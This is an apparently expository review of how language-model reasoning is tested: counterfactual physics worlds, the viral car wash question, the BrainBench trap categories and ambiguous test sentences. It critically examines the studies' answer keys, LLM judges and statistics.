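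Physics questions are open to the same confound. If a prompt explains that objects stop when the push stops, and then asks what a cart does when the push stops, the model only has to repeat a phrase. Asking for a number helps, because no word in the premise suggests "3 m/s". A tester can also add an "in reality" control by describing the F = mv world and then asking how fast the cart would go in our world after 4 seconds. A model that answers 3 m/s to both versions is applying the prompt's formula regardless of which world the question is about.

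### Whether the changed task is simply harder

A model's score can fall in a counterfactual world because the model reverts to the real-world answer, because the changed task takes more steps, or because the model has had little practice with it. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) concludes that the first cause explains the results of two small models trained with reinforcement learning, whose accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% on rules that contradict known facts. It supports this conclusion with the models' written reasoning, which is needed because any of the three could have caused the drop.

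The cart is a convenient example because its changed version is easier to calculate. Finding the speed from F = mv takes one division, while Newton's law also requires multiplying by time. In most tasks, the changed version may be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician looking for a note of a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

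Their own results suggest that practice matters more than the number of steps. Sums are even longer in base 8 than in base 9, yet GPT-4 got 60.2% right in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 16 needs six digits beyond 0 to 9 and base 11 needs only one, yet GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 56.5% in base 11. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so a model has seen far more of them. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised the base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%, so most of the original errors didn't come from a fixed inability to add in base 9.

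Another way to judge difficulty is to give people the same questions, as Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did with letter puzzles in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. If abc changes to abd, then ijk should change to ijl in the normal alphabet, but to ijm in one where m comes right after k. According to a summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), people did about as well with reordered alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with the reordered ones. The models could generally name the next letter in the new alphabet, so they could apply the changed rule on its own.

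Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) disputed the conclusion in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, presenting evidence that language models can generalise to reordered alphabets. The disagreement is partly about what the puzzle measures. Finding a letter's place in a scrambled list takes careful counting, a separate skill from seeing the analogy. People who can look back at a printed alphabet may find the counting trivial, so equal human scores don't prove that the two versions are equally hard for a model.

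Wrong answers are more direct evidence of whether a model fell back on real-world knowledge, because a model that did so should give the real-world answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes this as a frequent failure when a premise conflicts with stored knowledge. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found that it was rare. They replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics with invented ones, leaving the structure of the questions unchanged. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers were the true answer from the original article.

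With the altered pictures in CounterCount, by contrast, most wrong answers gave the usual number, probably because a rabbit with four ears still looks like a rabbit, while an article with every name replaced no longer brings the original to mind. A second experiment by Tighidet and colleagues fits this explanation. When they replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell until about half were new and then partly recovered, as if mixing true and invented details caused extra trouble. A problem about a cart in a world where F = mv resembles the rabbit picture, since everything in it is familiar except the rule.

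A test could measure lack of practice and pull separately by adding a third version, similar to the context-shifted puzzles, in which invented words replace force, mass and speed:

effect of unfamiliarity = score with the real rule − score with the invented rule

effect of pull = score with the invented rule − score with the counterfactual rule

Suppose a model scored 95% on the real version, 85% on the invented version and 60% on the counterfactual version. The 10-point drop from real to invented would come from unfamiliarity, and the further 25-point drop to counterfactual would come from interference from the real rule. The comparison works only if all three versions need the same calculation, such as a single division.

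Two benchmarks test the steps of a counterfactual task separately. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) gives image generators a scene that obeys real laws, a scene with a changed law and a stated outcome, and a scene with a changed law whose outcome the model has to deduce. A model that can draw the strange outcome when the prompt describes it, but not when it has to deduce it, has a problem with deduction rather than drawing. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) does something comparable with computer programs. OpenAI's o4-mini had little trouble accepting a changed condition. It was nearly perfect when it only had to apply one, but got less than half right when it first had to infer hidden facts from what the program had done.

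### Three parallel worlds

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, made the task harder by never stating the rule. The models read a list of observations in everyday language and had to work out the physics themselves. In the F = mv world, for instance, a block "halts where it is" when the pull ends, and twice the effort moves it at twice the pace. Each run had four stages:

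1. *Induction*: propose a small set of rules that explains all the observations.
2. *Formulation*: restate the rules precisely, with definitions and limits.
3. *Prediction*: use the restated rules to predict what happens in new situations.
4. *Review*: read the earlier work and report any mistakes.

Each stage ran in a new session, and the model saw only the final text of its earlier work, without the reasoning behind it. This lets a researcher see where a run went wrong. The prompt also banned words such as "acceleration", "friction" and "energy", even in a sentence saying that these concepts don't apply.

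Zhang designed three worlds, each meant to be harder than the last. The F = mv world changes one equation. The Aristotelian world follows the ancient theory in which heavy things fall faster, smoke rises by nature and a cart stops once nobody pushes it. This theory appears often in models' training data, nearly always described as wrong. In Decay World, measured quantities such as a pendulum's swing or a cup's temperature lose 1% of their value every second, with no friction or heat loss to cause it.

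Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did five runs in each world. To pass, a run had to succeed at induction, formulation and every prediction. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised, with no repetition and nothing left unresolved.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
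| Aristotelian | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

Many of the failures were not caused by a return to standard physics. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five runs but failed three of them because of badly organised rules. On content alone, 9 of the 15 runs in that world succeeded.

Gemini failed at induction in four of its F = mv runs, which Zhang attributes to the model reverting to F = ma. But three of those runs then passed every prediction, where F = ma would have given wrong answers, so whatever was wrong with the rules in those three runs did not affect the predictions.

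In the Aristotelian world, part of the answer key goes beyond the 12 observations. One question puts a feather in a chamber with no air, and the expected answer is that such a chamber can't exist, because Aristotle thought a vacuum was impossible. That rule isn't in the observations. Claude lost credit for predicting that the feather would fall straight down, but a model that reasoned only from the observations would have little reason to reject the question. Gemini made a clearer mistake when it predicted that an arrow drops as soon as it leaves the bow, although one observation describes an arrow flying on.

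Both worlds are more familiar than their physics suggests. In daily life, carts and furniture stop when people stop pushing them, so everyday text partly supports the "wrong" law. Some of the changes in *MaD Physics* (2026), a set of simulated environments, have no such support. In one, an object becomes harder to move in directions where it has recently accelerated.

### Right direction, wrong ratio

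Zhang highlights the numerical predictions in Decay World. All 60 had the right direction (the swing shrank and the tea cooled), but 23 (38%) had the wrong size. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with a Newtonian ratio.

A pendulum shows how this happens. It starts with a swing of 10 degrees, and after 30 seconds the keyed answer is

10 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.4 degrees.

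The typical error was to assume that energy loses 1% a second and to calculate everything else from that. A pendulum's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so the swing itself would shrink by only about half a percent a second, which gives

10 × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 8.6 degrees.

This contradicts the observations, in which the swing itself of a weight on a spring shrinks by 1% a second, from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. A model that makes this mistake includes the decay but calculates its amount with a relation from ordinary physics.

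However, the perfect score for direction is weak evidence of understanding. Every quantity in the observations goes down, so a model could answer "down" from the wording alone. Tea cools and tops slow down in ordinary life too, so the likely answer also has the right direction.

Some of the wrong ratios are also open to dispute. A rule that reduces every measurable quantity by 1% a second can't be consistent, because when a pendulum's angle shrinks by 1%, the height it reaches shrinks by about 2%. The observations resolve this ambiguity for springs, temperatures and spinning tops, but they give no figures for a marble in orbit, whose radius the models also had to predict. A model might reasonably apply the 1% reduction to the marble's speed and calculate the radius with ordinary mechanics, which otherwise still holds in that world. A count of the 23 errors by question would show how many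 depend on this choice.

### Self-review and judging

The models usually missed their own mistakes. When reviewing runs with at least one failure in the first three stages, they reported no error in 5 of 6 runs in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 in Decay World. The review didn't count toward passing. Judging the quality of the reviews would also require knowing how often models reported errors in runs that had none, since a model that always reported an error would score perfectly on this measure.

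The marking also had problems, because the two LLM judges often disagreed and neither was more reliable in every world. One judge was from the Claude family and the other from OpenAI, and both marked every stage. A human settled their disagreements if these exceeded 25%, which happened in all three worlds. The human agreed with the OpenAI judge in 14 of 17 disputes in the Aristotelian world, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the F = mv world and 12 of 18 in Decay World.

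In Decay World, the OpenAI judge sometimes flagged a banned word that wasn't in the response, or a word that wasn't on the banned list. Zhang found one of these errors in 16 of the judge's 18 disputed verdicts. Six of the 18 verdicts were correct, so at least four were correct despite faulty reasoning. The human reviewed only disputed cases, so any mistake that both judges made remains in the results.

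### How much the 45 runs can show

With 15 runs in a world, a pass rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 64%. For one model that passed 3 of 5 runs, the interval is 23% to 88%. These intervals are too wide to rank the three models, and Zhang presents the results as a description of the runs, not an estimate of the models' general performance.

The pass criterion also hides partial success. In Decay World, 37 of the 60 numerical predictions (62%) were right. If each prediction had an independent 62% chance of being right, a run that passed every earlier stage would get all four right only 14% of the time, or about 2 runs in 15. A score of 0 out of 15 is therefore compatible with models that usually calculate correctly. The strict criterion is reasonable for testing whether a model can build a complete theory without a mistake, but individual predictions are more informative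 than the pass rate on the narrower question of whether real-world physics influences its answers.

### Finding a changed law without a hint

Zhang's prompt warned the models that the physics might be unfamiliar. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave no such warning. They placed 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and invited them to explore for up to 100 turns. The models could push and throw things and build simple instruments. Fourteen of the rooms each had one law that differed from ordinary physics. In one, two balls rose whenever they came close together.

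A discovery counted only if the final report stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra did this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. The gap is partly due to the evidence requirement. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on experimental support.

One obstacle was failing to notice that something was odd. When a red ball started moving by itself in one room, GPT-6-Astra set aside its plan and investigated, while Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and continued its planned tests. Noticing was not enough to discover the altered laws, though. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each room, its discovery rate rose only to 28.6%. Some of its reports were true but incomplete. For example, one established that two red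 balls attracted each other but didn't work out how the attraction depended on distance.

A fifteenth room obeyed ordinary physics, to catch models that report strange laws everywhere. The LLM judge rejected 36.1% of the reports from this room. Some claimed altered laws where there were none (over-activation), and others gave poorly supported explanations of normal behaviour. For instance, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a gray floor tile was more slippery because a ball travelled further on it. The tile was only decoration, and the ball had already been moving before each push.

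## Everyday questions with an unstated requirement

Altered riddles and prompts about changed physics include the detail that decides the answer, but the car wash question leaves it out. In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kevin posted, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Most people would walk to a shop 50 metres away, so "walk" is the likely answer. It is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

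Kevin tried the question on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the post's spread to the technology forum Hacker News, where it collected 1,499 points and 943 comments. An article on the motoring site MotorBiscuit, *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot*, gives a version with 40 metres and mentions that the distance varied from user to user. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics on social media took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent, while its defenders complained that the prompt left out too much.

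### A general habit, not a remembered answer

Models fail altered riddles partly because they have memorised the originals, but the car wash question had no famous original whose answer was "walk". Models presumably gave that answer because their training data contained a lot of advice to walk short distances, which is right for nearly every errand. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) supports this explanation. As the distance grew, seven models shifted from recommending walking to recommending driving, and the curve was much the same for a car wash as for a coffee shop.

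The wrong answer to the altered locker puzzle, that ten lockers are open, contradicts the number of people in the text, but the wrong answer "walk" contradicts nothing in the text because the prompt never mentions where the car is. Jo connects this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. When someone acts, most facts stay the same and a few change, and a machine needs some way to tell which unstated facts matter. The prompt also doesn't state whether the car wash is open or whether the driver has the keys, but neither fact helps anyone choose between walking and driving.

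Unlike with an altered riddle, where recognition tends to mislead a model, recognising the car wash question helps it because the widely circulated answer is correct.

After finding that instructions placed before the question could completely change Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, Jo sorted the model's wrong answers. About 70% treated the question as a matter of distance. Another 20% or so added reasons such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One response told the user to drive the car through the wash bay after walking there, even though the car would still be at home.

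### Opper's test of 53 models

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why, with no other instructions. On the first run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Opper then asked each model ten more times.

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
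|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | DeepSeek v3.2, MiniMax M2.1 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

As a group, the models did about as well on repeated runs as on the single run, with scores that add up to 106 right answers out of 530, or 20%, compared with 21%. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with repetition, since only five of the 11 models that were right on the single run stayed right every time. One run per model was enough to estimate the average, but it gave a misleading result for some models. GLM-4.7, for example, was wrong on the single run and then right six times out of ten.

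Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly in its first run and incorrectly in the next ten. The first response justified driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. The later responses repeated this argument but concluded "walk". The one correct answer was therefore not based on sound reasoning, although it counted as a pass.

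Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's perfect score is also hard to interpret, because the model is small and older, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 4 out of 10. Opper didn't include a similar question whose right answer was "walk", so a model that takes the car into account gets the same score as one that answers "drive" by default.

Some readers had objected that people would fail too, so Opper asked the polling company Rapidata to put the same forced choice to 10,000 people. 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich describes them as having "two buttons and no time to think", and they had little incentive to answer carefully. If everyone who paid attention chose "drive" and everyone else pressed a button at random, half of the random presses would be "walk", so 57% of people must have pressed at random to produce 28.5% wrong answers. That seems like a lot. Some people probably saw "50 meters" and chose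 "walk" for the same reason as the models, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with 7 out of 10, was about as reliable as the average human, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5's score is how often one model was right over repeated runs, in which its answer changed, while 71.5% is the share of people who were right on a single try. That share would be the same if 71.5% of people always said "drive" and the rest never did. Wunderlich also puts people ahead of 48 of the 53 models, but by Opper's scores the number is 46, because seven models got at least 8 out of 10.

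Opper has a commercial interest in the result, because the article recommends giving models more context and promotes Opper's product for doing so. However, Opper published the data from every run, so anyone can check the counts.

### How later models answer

In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (3 May 2026), the blogger chorrocks reported 51 new runs, nearly all in ordinary chat apps. The wording was slightly different: "My car is dirty. The carwash is 100 feet away." Thirty of the responses were right. With reasoning switched off in ChatGPT, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in the same words. With reasoning on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving. Claude Opus 4.7 was right, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in all three modes.

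Each configuration got one run, and Opper's results show how misleading a single run of a model can be. Four identical responses also can't count as four independent failures. But GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in another test. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), a homemade test from the same month, gave 94 short questions to two GPT models (5.4 and 5.5) and two Claude Opus models (4.7 and 4.8) at various reasoning settings. All six runs scored 92 or 93, and only GPT-5.4 missed the car wash question.

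GPT-5.4 did get a reworded version right in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*. The choice was between walking and "take my car", and all six models chose the car. The new wording helps because it presents the car as something to bring along. Publicity may also have helped. Sonar Pro's response cited the published car wash test, explained why models fail it and named two that pass, and Claude Opus 4.6's response called the distance "a red herring".

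Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, told the company's magazine that the example no longer works on chatbots because it is on Reddit: "It's been learned." The failures in May show that not every model had learned it. Still, a right answer to the original wording is now weak evidence of grounding, because the model may have seen the solution in training or looked it up while answering.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests. The closest evidence on those models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 new questions meant to be easy for people. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Most wrong answers across all 18 models came from misreading images, and in 8% of wrong answers the model had answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise.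 Only 28 of the questions, on implied meaning and everyday physics, are similar to the car wash question. The results suggest that the newest models would usually answer a new question of that kind correctly, but the study didn't test this directly.

### From one question to twenty traps

A single question can't show what else a model gets wrong. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has 1,145 questions built around unmet requirements, such as having the car at the car wash. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has fewer questions but covers more kinds of mistake, with five questions in each of 20 categories.

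Tang defines each category by a shortcut, the reason it fails and the everyday knowledge needed to override it. In the category that includes the car wash question, the shortcut is to walk because the destination is near. It fails because the person has to bring an object, and the knowledge needed is that nobody can wash, repair or return an object that isn't there. The table shows seven of the categories, with the average accuracy of the eight models Tang tested.

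| Category | Shortcut | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | Choose the easiest way to travel, although an object must come along | 40.0% |
| Wrong vantage point | Look from the nearest place, although the target isn't visible from there | 40.0% |
| Default assumption | Fill in unstated details with a stereotype | 51.7% |
| Social intent | Take a request or a sarcastic remark literally | 56.7% |
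| Broken device | Use the broken device to solve the problem | 60.8% |
| Temporal impossibility | Recommend an action when it is already too late | 78.3% |
| Scale and growth | Expect steady growth where growth is exponential | 95.0% |

One question in the first category asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The keyed answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. In the broken-device category, a person whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the solution or call the provider. The keyed answer is to call, since googling needs the connection.

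The categories overlap. Googling how to restore an internet connection, for example, also fits Tang's "circular dependency" category, which covers recommending a tool that requires the thing it would provide. Each category is named for the shortcut its questions are designed to invite, so a model might fail the boat question for some other reason and still lower the score for "implicit physical constraint".

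Not all the categories test general habits. Tang's example of a default assumption, that a surgeon must be a man, is the basis of a well-known riddle. Tang suggests that the high score on exponential growth may also come from familiar puzzles, such as the one about lily pads that double in number every day.

### Scores and repeated runs

GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024, each scored 39.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode scored highest, at 80.3%. On the questions about implicit physical constraints, both GPT-4o models scored 0% and Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning scored 73%. The average for this category was 40%, which Tang calls "near chance", although guessing between two options would give 50%, and a score of 0% indicates that a model consistently chose the shortcut.

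Tang also measured *consistency*, the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every run. It averaged 10.3 points lower than accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had 74.0% consistency, 6.3 points below its accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 58.0% consistency and 74.3% accuracy.

These consistency figures depend on the number of runs, which is unclear. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs for each of the 100 questions. The category results are also consistent with three, since they move in steps of 6.7 points, or one response in 15, as five questions with three runs each would produce. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly has a 51% chance of being right three times in a row, but only an 11% chance of being right ten times in a row.

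If there were three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning gave 241 right answers, 222 of them on the 74 questions it always got right. On the other 26 questions, it was right only 19 times out of 78, so most of its errors were on questions it nearly always missed. Haiku's errors were more erratic, since it was right 49 times out of 126 on the 42 questions it didn't always get right.

### Reasoning mode and Chinese

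Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0. The effect varied a great deal by category:

| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social intent | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Answer already stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Implicit physical constraint | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Scope of a key word, such as "exactly" | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Everyday physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

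Tang calls this an "overthinking paradox" and suggests that further reasoning can lead a model from a correct first answer to a wrong one. Fifteen responses per category are too few to establish that. Claude's 6.7-point drop is one response, and GPT-5.4's 26.7-point drop is four. If one question went from right to wrong in all three runs, its category would lose 20 points. The gain on social intent is more credible because it is large for both models.

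Tang also translated the questions into Chinese to check whether the English wording caused the failures. Average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.0%. GPT-5.4 with reasoning lost 8.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning gained 6.0 points and reached 83.3%, the highest score in either language. The similar averages make it unlikely that the English wording explains most of the errors. They don't validate the answer key, though, because any mistakes in it carry over to the translated questions.

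### Questions that no model answered as the key requires

Question writers can't reliably judge how easy a question is for people without testing it on them. BrainBench has no human baseline, as Tang acknowledges, but Tang writes that every human immediately sees that a rental car has to be driven back to the agency, even if the agency is across the street. In Rapidata's survey, 28.5% of people got the nearly identical car wash question wrong. Kelly and colleagues had four people try each of 315 questions that were supposed to be easy, and fewer than three answered correctly on 64 of them.

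The lack of human answers matters most for three questions that no model answered correctly in any run. Tang regards them as blind spots that all the models share, but a mistaken or disputable answer key would produce the same result. The boat question shows how easily a key can be disputed. A boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail, so it could be sensible to walk to the dock and arrange a tow. If people reliably gave the keyed answers to the three questions, Tang's explanation would be the better one. If they gave the same answers as the models, the questions would probably be at fault, and a model that answered sensibly could score at most 97%.

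## Ambiguous wording and the intended reading

People who dispute an answer key, like the one for the question about sailing a damaged boat to the dock, often disagree about what the question means. Some test writers want a model to notice that a sentence has two readings, and others want it to find the less obvious one. Still others believe their question has only one reading, but people interpret it differently. These designs need different answer keys.

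| Design | Example | What a fair answer key accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice both readings | "John and Anna are married." Are they a couple? | An answer that gives both readings and what follows from each |
| Find the less obvious reading | "Fish fishermen catch eat worms." What eats worms? | Only the fish, because no other reading makes a complete sentence |
| Unintended ambiguity | "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly." Was Molly kissed? | Every answer that fits a reasonable reading, unless the writer rewords the question |

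### Two readings on purpose

The sentence about John and Anna comes from AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. The task is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second one true, makes it false or leaves it open. "John and Anna are married" makes "John and Anna are not a couple" false if it means they are married to each other, but leaves it open if it means only that each of them has a spouse. The answer key therefore gives an ambiguous pair a label for each reading. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous, and the rest have a single label.

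Liu and colleagues also showed why an answer key that allows only one label would be unfair here. When nine people had to choose a single label for this pair, five chose "open" and four chose "false". All nine chose "false" after the researchers changed the wording to "married to each other", so the split came from the ambiguous sentence rather than poor comprehension. Across the ambiguous pairs, people accepted 96.7% of the true readings as possible when these were written out.

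The models of early 2023 did badly. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts to spell out the readings itself, compared with about 90% of the readings in the dataset. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that a sentence might mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and could *only* mean the second. These scores are out of date, and later studies of ambiguity mostly use other tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

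### An unusual reading, and an unintended one

"Fish fishermen catch eat worms" means that the fish that fishermen catch eat worms. Most readers first take "fishermen catch" as the main statement and get stuck at "eat". An answer key can list only the harder reading as correct, as long as people reach that reading when they have time to think.

Asking whether the sentence is grammatical is riskier. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) did this and counted "no" as an error by GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5. But when *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) asked 120 people, the average rating was 2.19 on a scale from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical). The paper reports that people disagreed with the linguists' verdict on six of seven such sentences,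 using 3.5 as the dividing line. With the scale's true midpoint, 4, the count would be five.

The question about Molly is also from Dentella and colleagues, who count "no" as correct because the text mentions only a kiss that Molly gave. They acknowledge that some readers might think of kissing as mutual and answer "yes". A careful reader could also reply that the text doesn't settle the question. Asking "Does the text say that anyone kissed Molly?" would rule out that last answer. If the question isn't reworded, the answer key should accept the other two answers as well, as the permissive coding of the altered riddles did.

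### Grice's principle and charitable repair

People settle most ambiguities without noticing, because they consider why the speaker is speaking. They rely on what the philosopher Paul Grice called the *cooperative principle*, the assumption that people in a conversation will contribute what its purpose requires at that point. In particular, they expect remarks to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary.

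In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, since the remark would otherwise be pointless. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, describes this kind of reasoning as inference to the best explanation of why the speaker chose those words. It isn't deduction, so the driver could be wrong and the garage may be closed.

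Someone who hears a question similarly assumes that the asker wants to know the answer, has mentioned the details because they matter, and doesn't mean an obvious slip of the tongue literally. The writer of a trick question deliberately violates these assumptions. One of Dentella and colleagues' prompts describes a plane crash on a border and ends with "where should the survivors be buried?" A cooperative listener might assume the asker meant the victims and answer that question instead. A grader who wanted an objection to "survivors" would mark this *charitable repair* as a failure to notice the trick.

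People also repair questions without realizing it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. The answer doesn't reveal whether they missed the wrong name or noticed it and politely ignored it. A tester can find out by asking afterwards who built the Ark and whether the question was correct. A model deserves credit if it states its repair, for example by writing "assuming you mean the victims". If it repairs the question silently, its answer looks the same as that of a model that missed the error.

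Research on implied meaning gives some reason to doubt that charitable reading is a common cause of models' mistakes. In *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, overly literal answers made up 79% of models' errors on the English items written for the test and 66% on the Chinese ones. In longer dialogues, literal answers also made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's. Models that often take too little account of a speaker's intention seem unlikely to be habitually too generous in interpreting it. But these are shares of errors on other kinds of question, so they can't rule out charitable repair in a particular case.

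### Is the car wash question ambiguous?

The car wash question doesn't specify where the car is. Grice's principle gives one reason to think it is already at the car wash, because people seldom ask about a choice when one of the options would defeat their purpose. If the asker is sincere, walking must be a real option, perhaps because a friend has dropped the car off, and "walk" is then good advice. Some of the 28.5% of people who chose "walk" in Opper's survey may have understood the question this way.

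The same principle supports "drive". *The Car Wash Test*, an essay on Substack, argues that a listener should assume the ordinary case when the speaker mentions nothing unusual. Ordinarily, the car is with its owner and in working order. An owner who had left the car at the car wash would realise that nobody could guess this, and would mention it. "Drive" would also be an odd option for someone whose car was elsewhere. The argument for "drive" is stronger because it doesn't require an unmentioned friend or a second car, but it doesn't rule out the other reading.

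Whether the wording caused the models' errors is a separate question that experiments can help answer. When Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user profile that included the car's model, location and parking status, accuracy rose only from 0% to 30%. If the model had been unsure where the car was, the profile should have removed most of the errors. In another condition, Jo told the model to work through the situation, task, action and result in turn. This added no facts about the car, yet accuracy rose to 85%. Each condition had 20 trials, so the model answered correctly 6 times with the profile and 17 times with the instruction. The original question evidently contained enough information for the model to reach "drive" once it had to state the goal.

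The models' explanations also count against the charitable reading. In their benchmark of unmet requirements, Wu and colleagues specified that the car wash was 50 metres "away from my home". One model still recommended walking and gave mobility problems as the only reason to drive. Its explanation never mentioned that the car might already be there, as it naturally would have if the advice depended on that.

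Two other findings don't settle whether models forget about the car or assume it is already at the car wash. In *The Model Says Walk*, hiding or contradicting the distance moved all seven models toward "drive", while changes to the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. A model that had forgotten about the car would behave like this, but so would a model that assumed the car was already there, because the trip would then be an ordinary errand and the choice would depend on distance. In *The car wash problem*, a LessWrong post, adding that the car needs to be at the station fixed the answer. That sentence removes the ambiguity but also gives away the decisive detail, so the success fits either explanation.

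A better control would specify that the car is in the driveway and that the owner wants it washed at the car wash, without adding that the car has to get there. For the original wording, a fair answer key would accept both "drive" and "drive, unless the car is already there". It could still reject an unexplained "walk", since the listener has no reason to expect the car to be there already.

### The dispute over "minimally complex" statements

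The question about Molly was one of 40 that Dentella and colleagues wrote to be as simple as possible, with common verbs, no negation and three or five named people. They gave each question to seven models three times with no limit on answer length and three times with a request for a one-word answer. They ran most of these tests in December 2023. Four hundred people each answered half of the questions three times.

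As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, with 83% right, followed by Llama 2 and Falcon at 66%. People scored about 90%. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language, possibly because they had no mechanism for combining grammar with meaning.

A group led from Princeton disputed both sides of this comparison. Its reanalysis was first released as the 2025 preprint by Goldberg and colleagues, then published in a journal as *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The group put the same questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the statements and the question together, as in the original study, and the other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared. The table combines the group's results with one-word answers from the original study.

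| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| o1-mini and GPT-5 (added in the reanalysis) | 100% |
| People in the original study | 90% |
| People who could reread the statements | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| People who could not reread them | 73.0% |

Whether the original study overestimated people depends on what it was supposed to measure. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without rereading because people normally hear or read language once, in order. But a model has access to the whole text while it answers, as they concede, so the people who could reread are the closer comparison. Those people beat every model in the original study. The new experiment shows that the sentences are hard to understand in one reading, which undermines the description "minimally complex", but it doesn't overturn the original ranking under the original conditions.

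Nor do Rakshit and colleagues fully explain why even their rereading group scored about five points below the original participants. They point to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they believe the original average included. Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out. Even with the checks included, the effect would be tiny. They made up 5% of the trials, so if everyone passed them, a score of 85.2% would become

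0.95 × 85.2% + 5% ≈ 85.9%.

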